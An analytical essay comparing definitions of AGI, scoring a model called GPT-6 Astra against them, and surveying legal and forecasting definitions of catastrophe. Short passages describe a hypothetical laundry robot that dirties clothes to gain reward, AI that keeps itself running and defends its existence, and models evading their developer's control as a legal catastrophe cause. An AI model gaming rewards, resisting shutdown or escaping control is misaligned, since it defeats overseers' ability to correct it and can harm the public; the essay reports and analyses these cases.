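Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value we place on solving it. C is a *curriculum*, a sequence of training situations that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of that curriculum. The sum runs over all such curricula, so a system that reaches the required level only some of the time gets a lower score.

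Chollet measures the other three quantities by Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task. *Priors* are the share of S that the system contains before training. *Experience* is the relevant information that is new to the system at each training step, summed over all steps and divided by the length of S. *Difficulty* is the share of S that remains unexplained given the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. It is zero if that program also solves the final task.

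Suppose S is 1,000 bits long and a system contains 200 of them from the start, so its priors are 0.2. Training supplies another 400 relevant bits, so its experience is 0.4. If the difficulty is also 0.4, the fraction is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. A slower learner with the same priors needs to see the same material several times to learn it. If its experience adds up to 1.8, its fraction is 0.4 / 2.0 = 0.2, although both systems end up with the same skill. A system whose makers built in the whole solution scores zero on this task because it has nothing left to work out.

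Like Legg and Hutter's measure, these quantities are uncomputable and depend on the reference machine. Chollet acknowledges that the value ω is also a matter of choice. To measure human-like intelligence, he would give no value to tasks that are not part of human life.

Bennett thinks this makes the measure highly subjective. He prefers a direct comparison, in which one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and some more. This avoids the problem of weights, but it can't rank a person against a language model, or any other two systems that can each do something the other can't.

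### The ARC tests

Since nobody can compute the formula, Chollet built a test that follows some of its principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each task shows, on average, about three pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One task, for instance, is to complete a symmetrical pattern. The tasks require no language or schooling, only ideas that people may be born with, such as that objects persist, that agents have goals, and that small collections can be counted. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare solutions to them.

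An ARC score is the share of tasks solved, so it measures skill at unfamiliar puzzles and leaves out the denominator of Chollet's formula. This omission matters because systems with similar accuracy on ARC differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). Chollet also acknowledged in 2019 that he hadn't measured how difficult each task was or shown that success on ARC predicts success at anything else.

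The test also proved easier to prepare for than he had hoped. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes that newer models have in effect practised for both the original test and its 2025 successor, whether or not their makers intended it. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, millions of times over. As part of its evidence, the Foundation reports that Gemini 3 used ARC's standard number code for colours while solving a task, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This suggests that the model had seen ARC material before, though one example can't show how much such training helped.

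The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need. AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, but the Foundation scored GPT-6 Astra above 60% in September.

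Counting actions brings ARC closer to Chollet's idea of experience, since a player that tries everything at random needs many more moves. But the count leaves out how much computation the system uses and everything it learned before the game began. If a person and a system each finish in forty moves, they score the same, even if the system computed for an hour before each move. The definition is also ambiguous, because "any skill a human can" acquire could mean any skill a typical person can acquire or any skill that at least one person can. Only the second reading includes playing the violin at a concert level, which a typical person can't learn to do.

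Efficiency in acquiring skills is a good explicatum for the learning sense of "AGI", which definitions based on present abilities miss. It is less similar to the full range of what people mean by the word. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. A model that came with an expert's knowledge of virology and never learned anything more would score badly on Chollet's measure, yet it might help someone make a pathogen. For claims about risk, his measure can therefore supplement but not replace a measure of what systems can already do.

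It is also the least simple of these definitions, and its full form is the hardest to use. It has been fruitful mainly as a guide for designing tests, which was Chollet's stated purpose. He offered it as a useful target for researchers and did not claim that it was the one true definition of intelligence.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the basis for most major intelligence tests. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by how closely people's scores on them correlate. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

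Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the theory into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and define AGI as a system that scores 100%. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6% | 10% |
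| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what somebody said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the odd one out in a picture | 0% | 4% |
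| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The columns do add up to 27% and 57%. Both models now have successors, so the figures don't describe the best systems of 2026.

This definition is much easier to apply than a sum over all environments. Aguilera Briones credits it with taking its domains from a theory that predates the dispute about AI, so nobody can drop an inconvenient domain after seeing a system's results. But he notes that it doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. The structure comes from psychology, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt the tests and weight the scores.

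Hendrycks and colleagues also specify tasks, with examples, instead of fixing a set of questions. Doing well on the examples is not enough, since the examiner should use the best tests available at the time. This avoids Hempel's worry that each new test defines a new concept, and makes it harder to train a system on the answers. Examiners may disagree, however. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to produce their own estimates and to judge whether other people's are reasonable. Ruth and Omar would therefore have to name an examiner before they bet.

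The definition differs from the ordinary concept of general intelligence more than it appears to. A well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and many educated people with perfect hearing would lose some for rhythm and musical judgement, yet all of them clearly have general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a score of 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, rather than everyone with a degree.

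Hendrycks and colleagues also had to decide which human abilities to leave out. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares their ten domains with a list of sixteen broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who also co-wrote the AGI definition. It finds that the ten domains exclude six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives half the total weight to sensory and motor ability. A system with perfect cognitive abilities and no body would score 100% on the ten-domain scale but only 50% on this one.

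### Full marks in nine domains and zero in memory

Suppose that a system gets full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is

(9 × 100% + 0%) / 10 = 90%.

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Since one score is zero, the mean is zero.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that retains nothing from one session to the next could be generally intelligent. He objects to equal weights, which give a system nine points for scoring 90% on speed regardless of its memory. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn about their own total score. They say a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would suffer from "amnesia", and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

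Zero is not necessarily the better summary. The geometric mean is zero for any system that scores zero in at least one domain, so it ranks a pocket calculator level with the system that has full marks in nine. It also ranks GPT-4 level with GPT-5. If generality is partly a matter of range, the arithmetic mean measures it better. A zero would also misdescribe Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953 but still scored above average on IQ tests. He could not have held most jobs, however, and the arithmetic mean of 90% is badly misleading for predicting whether an employer could use a system in place of a person.

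The geometric mean is also less strict than the zero suggests. A tiny improvement in memory changes it enormously.

| Score in long-term memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses the formula for a whole family of means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ,

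M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p = 1 and the harmonic mean when p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. Fourati averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1 instead of choosing a single value. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

Fourati replaces each zero score with 10⁻⁶, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. He therefore reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, when strictly it is zero. Using 10⁻¹² instead would give about 4%. (He also starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, not 57%, but that makes little difference.) The 16% score is not very exact, because it depends so heavily on a number chosen for convenience.

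Fourati supports his measure by noting that the 24% it gives GPT-5 is closer than 58% to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other. Harder puzzles would have lowered the ARC-AGI-2 results and favoured a mean that gives lower scores.

Whether AGI has arrived does not depend on the choice of mean or weights, because each of these means reaches 100% only when every domain does, as long as no weight is zero. The choice of mean affects only claims about how close a system is, such as "GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI". Even with the arithmetic mean, a score of 57% does not indicate how much time or effort the remaining 43 points will take.

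### Whether human tests keep their meaning for machines

Psychologists can use a short test as evidence of a wider ability because test scores correlate with that ability among people. Someone who can repeat a long list of digits, for example, usually does well at other tasks that require holding information in mind. The same inference can fail for a machine, which can store a million digits without being able to do anything else.

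Chollet made this objection years before Hendrycks and colleagues proposed their definition. In the 1960s, a researcher called Evans wrote a program that solved the geometric analogies found in IQ tests. Chollet argues that in such cases the programmer has solved the problems and the machine only carries out the solution. He concluded that human taxonomies of ability should at best inspire tests for machines. He would also leave out abilities that people acquire through schooling, such as reading and writing. That standard would exclude general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which provide 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

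Hendrycks and colleagues answer part of this objection. They test many narrow abilities separately, so that strength in one is less likely to hide weakness in another, and they advise examiners to reword questions in case a company has trained its model on the originals. They also warn against mistaking a workaround for the missing ability, as when a model with no lasting memory rereads a very long record of earlier conversations, or one that invents facts looks them up. These precautions make it more likely that a machine has the narrow ability a test is meant to measure, but they do not show that the abilities support one another in machines as they do in people.

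The same gap weakens the case for stricter averages. Fourati cites evidence that weak working memory limits human reasoning, and infers that a severe weakness in one domain should pull down the whole score. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. But GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, which would be extraordinary in a person, who would have had to learn the mathematics. Whether a missing ability limits a machine depends on the task, and researchers would have to test machines to find out.

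### From abilities to jobs and dangers

Drawing conclusions about jobs or safety from these definitions requires a further premise. For universal intelligence, the premise would be that agents that get high rewards in simple environments also do well in complicated real ones. For Chollet's definition, it would be that a system that learns new puzzles quickly will also learn accountancy or hacking quickly. Chollet expected something similar from any system that solved ARC at a human level, but he called his claims highly speculative.

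Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and does not directly predict automation. They use "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. They also separately define AI that could design a pandemic pathogen, AI that could attack a country's infrastructure, and AI that could keep itself running and defend its existence. Some of these could arrive before AGI, so a government that wants a warning should test for each danger directly.

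A high score would not show how dangerous a system is either, because the points don't reflect how much each ability contributes to risk. Planning is worth one point in a hundred, the same as musical judgement. Two systems could both score 99%, one because it can't plan and the other because it can't tell which of two notes is higher.

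## Comparing the AGI definitions on one set of criteria and one system

Three authors have published comparisons of rival definitions of intelligence or AGI using explicit criteria. Two use Carnap's four criteria, and each concludes that his own definition does best. The third uses his own criteria and proposes no definition of AGI.

### Two rankings by Carnap's criteria

Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets the goal of a research project. He adapts Carnap's criteria to find a working definition of intelligence. To be similar enough to the ordinary concept, the definition must apply to an average person, allow animals and machines to qualify, and exclude a program that only sorts lists. To be exact, it must avoid undefined words such as "mind" and "thinking",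 and to be fruitful, it must identify the features of human intelligence that engineers need to reproduce. Wang gives no scores. He thinks we can usually say which of two definitions does better on a criterion, but that each researcher has to choose how much each criterion matters.

He sorts existing definitions into five groups, according to what a machine must have in common with people.

| What the machine must share | Example | Wang's objection |
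|---|---|---|
| Brain structure | A simulated brain | It demands human intelligence in particular, as if every aircraft had to fly like a bird |
| Behaviour | Turing's imitation game | An intelligent alien would fail |
| Problems solved | Doing the jobs people do | It doesn't explain why these problems need intelligence and others don't |
| Mental functions | Reasoning, learning, planning | Researchers build each function separately and can't combine them |
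| A general principle | Making the best decision that experience allows | Most people will doubt it until someone builds a convincing system |

Wang's own definition belongs to the last group. He proposes that intelligence is an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited computing power, must handle new tasks as they arrive, and cannot restrict their content. Adapting means using past experience to prepare for the future, and an attempt still counts as adapting if the future turns out differently and the system does worse as a result.

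This definition excludes the sorting program, as Wang wanted, but it also reclassifies some clear cases. A machine that did every office job better than people by following fixed procedures would have no intelligence by Wang's definition, although most people who worry about AGI would want the term to cover it. Wang's own reasoning program, NARS, would count as intelligent before it had learned to do anything useful. His definition is therefore a candidate for the learning sense of "AGI" but a poor one for the range and level senses.

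Wang's main evidence that his definition is fruitful is that it guided the design of NARS. This shows that the definition can guide research, but Legg and Hutter's formula is also associated with a design, the theoretical agent AIXI. Wang admires the formula's exactness and simplicity. He objects that AIXI needs unlimited computation, and that we don't usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility.

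Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes the four criteria from Wang but uses them to look for one definition that allows fair comparisons between people, between machines, and between people and machines. He counts a term as exact only if it means the same for people and machines. "Memory" is not exact in this sense, because we can add memory to a computer but not to a person. A definition is fruitful if researchers can feasibly test for the property and if systems that do better on the test also tend to do better in similar real situations. He rejects any definition that seriously fails one of the criteria, and looks for the best balance among the rest.

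Chen examines six definitions: IQ scores, complex problem-solving, maximising reward, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning, and prediction. IQ scores are easy to obtain, but infants have none, and a developer can train a machine for the test. Complex problem-solving is a simple definition but not an exact one, because what counts as "complex" varies between solvers. Chen also imagines a person controlling a strong, fast robot from inside it. Together they can solve more problems than the person alone, although the mind is the same.

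To argue against defining intelligence by reward, he describes a laundry robot that dirties clean clothes to earn more reward by washing them. He thinks this differs from what we mean by intelligence. But we often call people clever for exploiting a bonus scheme, even if we disapprove. The example is better evidence that an intelligent system can pursue a bad goal, and a definition that excluded such a robot would be dangerous for discussing risk.

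Chen thinks prediction explains a great deal and is practical to test, but that it leaves out how a prediction leads to action or benefit. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. He concludes that this is the most satisfactory of the definitions he considered.

His procedure gives simplicity more influence than Carnap did, because a serious lack of it is enough to reject a definition. He objects to IQ scores partly because they combine many subtests with different weights.

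Wang and Chen use the same criteria, but each ranks his own definition first. Their rankings needn't contradict each other, because a definition that helps someone build a machine may be a poor one for comparing machines with people. Each could also have reached his ranking without bias, because he built his definition to avoid the faults he had found in the others, so it does well when he looks for those faults again. For the same reason, ranking first adds little support for either definition. It would add more if somebody else had fixed the purpose and the weights in advance and then done the scoring.

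### Scores for reaching a public verdict

Aguilera Briones calls his method DAF-AGI, short for Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI. Its purpose is adjudication, which means enabling independent judges to decide publicly whether a system is AGI. He says that people who want a definition for forecasting or early warning should expect different marks. He asks five questions about each definition:

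1. Does it provide a test whose result independent judges could reproduce?
2. Does it require breadth, over a range of tasks that the person claiming AGI can't choose afterwards?
3. Does it say whether the system must act on its own?
4. Does it say exactly whom or what to compare the system with?
5. Will results stay comparable over time, even if someone revises the test?

Each answer gets a mark of low, partial or high, with a written reason.

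| Definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

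He also considers the view that no single definition of AGI is available or desirable. It gets a low mark because it offers no test, and no marks on the other criteria.

Aguilera Briones doesn't add up the marks, but they are enough to rule out the first definition and the Charter's. The Charter's does at least as well as the first on every question, and Levels of AGI does at least as well as the Charter's. Of the remaining three, Levels of AGI is clearer about autonomy, and the other two have better tests and comparisons. Those two have identical marks, although one measures what a system can do and the other measures how efficiently it learns.

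Simplicity, Carnap's fourth criterion, could have broken this tie, but DAF-AGI doesn't score the definitions on it. Aguilera Briones says he respects the criterion by using only three levels and no total, which applies it to the scoring system instead of the definitions.

In a separate audit, he records who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, whether anyone can appeal, and who may revise the definition. He finds that OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition, has money at stake in the verdict, and has named nobody to certify it. ARC's creators are more open about their incentives and revisions, but they still design the tasks. He doesn't score these findings, because a company's interest in a verdict doesn't make its definition false.

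Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the rules and gave every mark himself. He says plainly that nobody has tested whether independent judges would agree with him, and he invites others to try. They would need to agree on much more than a few marks. His table has 8 highs, 13 partials and 4 lows, so a judge who assigned marks at random in the same proportions would match him, on average, in

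(8/25)² + (13/25)² + (4/25)² ≈ 0.40

of the cases, or about 10 out of 25.

Some of his marks are open to dispute. He gives the ten-ability definition a high mark for its test, but Hendrycks and colleagues let examiners choose the tests and expect the examiners' estimates to differ. "Partial" seems to fit his own rule better. He also put together the first definition in the table himself, from arguments people commonly make. Someone who wanted to defend that definition could have listed the tasks in advance and earned better marks.

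He then applies the definitions to a claim he also composed from common arguments: current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim can hold only under the first definition, and only if we accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. Levels of AGI rates the systems "Emerging". They fail the ten-ability definition because of poor memory, and the learning definition because the best entry in a 2025 competition solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. We can't judge the claim under the Charter's definition without evidence that machines can replace workers on a large scale.

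The claim sounds convincing partly because it mentions a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same standard, but they require a system to match that adult in all ten domains, while the claim requires only "many" tasks. A defender could reply that a system that does most of an educated adult's paid work shouldn't also have to solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but he treats it as an argument for choosing a different definition, and he thinks supporters of that definition should make the argument openly.

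The evidence about puzzles has already dated. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time. "I think it might be about this model," he added (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) also quotes Brockman as saying that we are moving into the AGI era, whether we credit "this model, the last one, or the next one". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is more definite than his remarks. OpenAI didn't formally make the claim in its launch materials (Business Standard, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives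 AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*).

"Astra is AGI" is false if Astra does not meet the definition. Brockman's remark at the launch could still be true in that case, because it is a guess about where people will later draw the line. His second statement rules out even less, since it allows for three different models.

Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The Provider Adapter harness was also cheaper to run, at $19,000 instead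 of $26,000, according to the software developer Simon Willison.

On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Many reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, and this made the improvement look almost thirteenfold. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the mistake and admits that the site's own coverage had made it too.

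OpenAI had already argued in July that the official harness underrated its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting Sol retain its reasoning and condense its history. There is a good case for allowing this, since we let human players remember their reasoning between moves. But ARC Prize needs a common set-up to compare models from different companies. The Standard score is better for that comparison, and the Provider Adapter score is better evidence of what people can get Astra to do. The choice resembles Chen's example of the person in the robot, because it depends on whether we are testing the model alone or with its equipment.

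Despite the 99.9% score, ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that [Astra] is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike most situations outside a test. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, nevertheless called Astra the best model the organization had tested.

Within eleven weeks, other models had similar scores. ARC Prize lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. We can compare these with Astra's 62.7% only if they come from the Standard harness. On the same list, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so a high score on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

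### The verdict under each definition

Astra's results on office work are less impressive than its results on games. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

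In this table, "no evidence" means that neither these work tests nor ARC-AGI-3 can decide the matter.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Better than people at most cognitive tasks | Met, if the speaker chooses the tasks | The definition doesn't specify any tasks |
| Levels of AGI, Emerging row | Met | Systems of 2024 already qualified |
| Levels of AGI, Competent row | No evidence | The tests don't compare Astra with the median skilled adult across most tasks |
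| OpenAI's Charter | No evidence | The tests cover some computer work, not most valuable work |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No evidence | The tests don't compare Astra with the top tenth of each profession |
| HLMI | Not met | People still do many physical tasks better than machines |
| Full automation of labour | Not met | Many physical occupations still need people |
| Universal intelligence | No evidence | Nobody can compute the score, and the formula sets no threshold |
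| Learning any skill as efficiently as people (ARC Prize) | No evidence | Astra did so in games, which are a small part of what people learn |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No evidence | The tests don't give a score for each of the ten domains |

Astra meets the two loosest definitions in the table, which earlier systems had already met. It doesn't meet two others, which require machines to do physical work. None of these four verdicts depends on anything new about Astra. Its launch results could matter only for the other six definitions, and they don't settle whether Astra meets any of them.

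Astra is clearly not AGI under another definition, from the AI researcher Gary Marcus. He published ten conditions for AGI and said that Astra meets one or two of them. He was responding to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who had declared that AGI had arrived. According to Business Today, Marcus complained that Huang had offered no evidence or definition.

### What more testing could settle

Nobody disputes that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. People disagree about which score should count because they disagree about what to include in the system, and running the games again would not settle that. More runs could, however, show how much other companies' models gain from their own adapters.

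Knoop's doubt is partly empirical. He can accept ARC Prize's definition and still ask whether a system that learns closed games efficiently can also learn other things efficiently. Researchers could give several models an unfamiliar job, such as taking over a small shop's accounts with no instructions, and measure how much help each one needs. If the models with the highest ARC-AGI-3 scores needed no less help than the others, those scores would be poor evidence of AGI even by ARC Prize's definition.

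Tests could also fill most of the gaps in the table. An examiner could score Astra in each of the ten domains, and a single score below 100% would mean that it fails that definition. Comparing Astra with skilled adults on the same tasks would help place it on the Levels of AGI grid, but someone would first have to choose the tasks. For the Charter, researchers could compare Astra with workers in a wide sample of occupations and record how much supervision it needed. They would still have to decide how to measure "most" work.

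No result could show that Huang is wrong until he says what he means by AGI. If he chose the Emerging row, he would be right, and Marcus could still be right that Astra fails most of Marcus's own ten conditions. They would then agree about what Astra can do and disagree only about which definition of AGI to use.

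## Defining catastrophe

Legislators and forecasters have set very different numerical thresholds for "catastrophe". In three American states, a risk can be catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people with serious injury. In the best-known forecasting tournament on the subject, a tenth of humanity had to die for an event to count as a catastrophe. Some philosophers use no number and define the worst catastrophes by what humanity permanently loses.

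### One definition in three states

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. A database of AI laws has the text (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)), which defines "catastrophic risk" rather than catastrophe. This is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, will materially contribute to harm that meets three conditions:

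1. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property exceeds $1 billion.
2. The harm arises from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

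The law excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced the Act's original term with "catastrophic risk" and specified that the harm must come from a single incident. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)) and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) both repeat California's thresholds, causes and exclusions. Both laws take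 effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but developers in Illinois have another year to publish a safety framework.

The numbers are exact, but legislators could have chosen others. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets its threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The two thresholds in the enacted laws also don't add together. An incident that killed 50 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither, but one that seriously injured 51 people and destroyed nothing would meet the first. The laws don't define "serious injury" or "single incident", and don't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material".

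The list of causes creates distinctions that aren't part of the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe". If a model carries out a cyberattack on its own and destroys $2 billion of property, the harm qualifies. The same attack with the same losses probably doesn't qualify if a criminal directs the model, because the clause about helping people covers only weapons. A court might decide, however, that a model obeying a criminal has evaded its developer's control.

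A summary can easily lose this exactness. The law requires both the harm and one of the causes, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the three causes as four alternatives. On that reading, a model that briefly escaped its user's control and harmed nobody would meet the definition. The summary also gives "50 or more" people instead of "more than 50", so an incident with exactly 50 victims would meet its casualty threshold but not the law's.

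### What the single-incident condition removes

Suppose that two million people with a serious illness follow a chatbot's advice for ten years. In that time 110,000 of them die, when only 100,000 would have died without the advice. The advice has caused 10,000 deaths, but nobody can identify the victims, because any of the 110,000 might have died anyway. A court could establish the total only by relying on a disputed estimate of how many would have died without the advice. After an explosion or a poisoning, by contrast, investigators can usually list the victims.

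With the single-incident condition, courts don't have to make that estimate. The condition makes the definition more exact by excluding harms that are diffuse, slow or both. But people call famines and long epidemics of drug addiction catastrophes, so it also makes the definition somewhat less similar to the ordinary concept.

This trade-off is reasonable for the laws' main purpose. They require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, to avoid false statements about those risks, and to report particular incidents to a state office or agency. That office or agency can't do much with a rise in the death rate that only becomes visible after ten years. The low threshold suits a law meant to give early warning. But the definition is not fruitful for measuring the total harm AI does, and with three causes and three exclusions it isn't simple.

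The laws partly compensate with a second term, "critical safety incident", which has a much lower threshold. If developers lose control of a frontier model and one person is hurt, they have to report it. The chatbot's 10,000 victims still wouldn't appear in any report, because nobody lost control of the chatbot.

### The European Union's two terms

The EU's AI Act does not define catastrophe. The closest terms among its 68 definitions (European Commission's *Article 3*) are "serious incident" and "systemic risk", and neither definition specifies a number of deaths or a sum of money. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged.

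A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- the death of a person or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is therefore enough. This is a useful threshold for collecting reports, but nobody would call every such incident a catastrophe.

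The European Union's *AI Act* defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of their negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale". Recital 110 of the Act gives examples, including major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of false or discriminatory content.

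This definition includes the diffuse harms that the American laws leave out, but it has no threshold for "significant" or "at scale". Its reference point also moves, because high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Read literally, this means a model can lose them when a competitor releases a better one, even though it is just as dangerous as before. The Act limits this problem by presuming that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. A company can use this figure to determine whether the rules apply to it, but not whether a particular harm is bad enough to count.

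"Systemic risk" is similar to a broad sense of social harm, not to catastrophe. A regulator may find it fruitful because it can cover dangers that nobody foresaw when the Act was written, but two forecasters couldn't use it to settle a bet.

### Definitions by death toll

Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote in their 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would not be a global catastrophe, but one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would be. They deliberately left the cases in between undecided. This definition stays close to ordinary usage and is precise enough to decide which subjects belong in a book, but a forecaster needs a single threshold.

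The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, split existential catastrophe into two questions, one about extinction and one about catastrophe, which they defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, explains this split in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

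The definition is simple, and a death toll is much easier to check than "systemic risk", but the time limit excludes some of the worst disasters in history. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades, and it isn't clear that any recorded event would qualify. A famine that killed 1.5% of today's population every year for fifteen years would kill more than a fifth of us and still not count.

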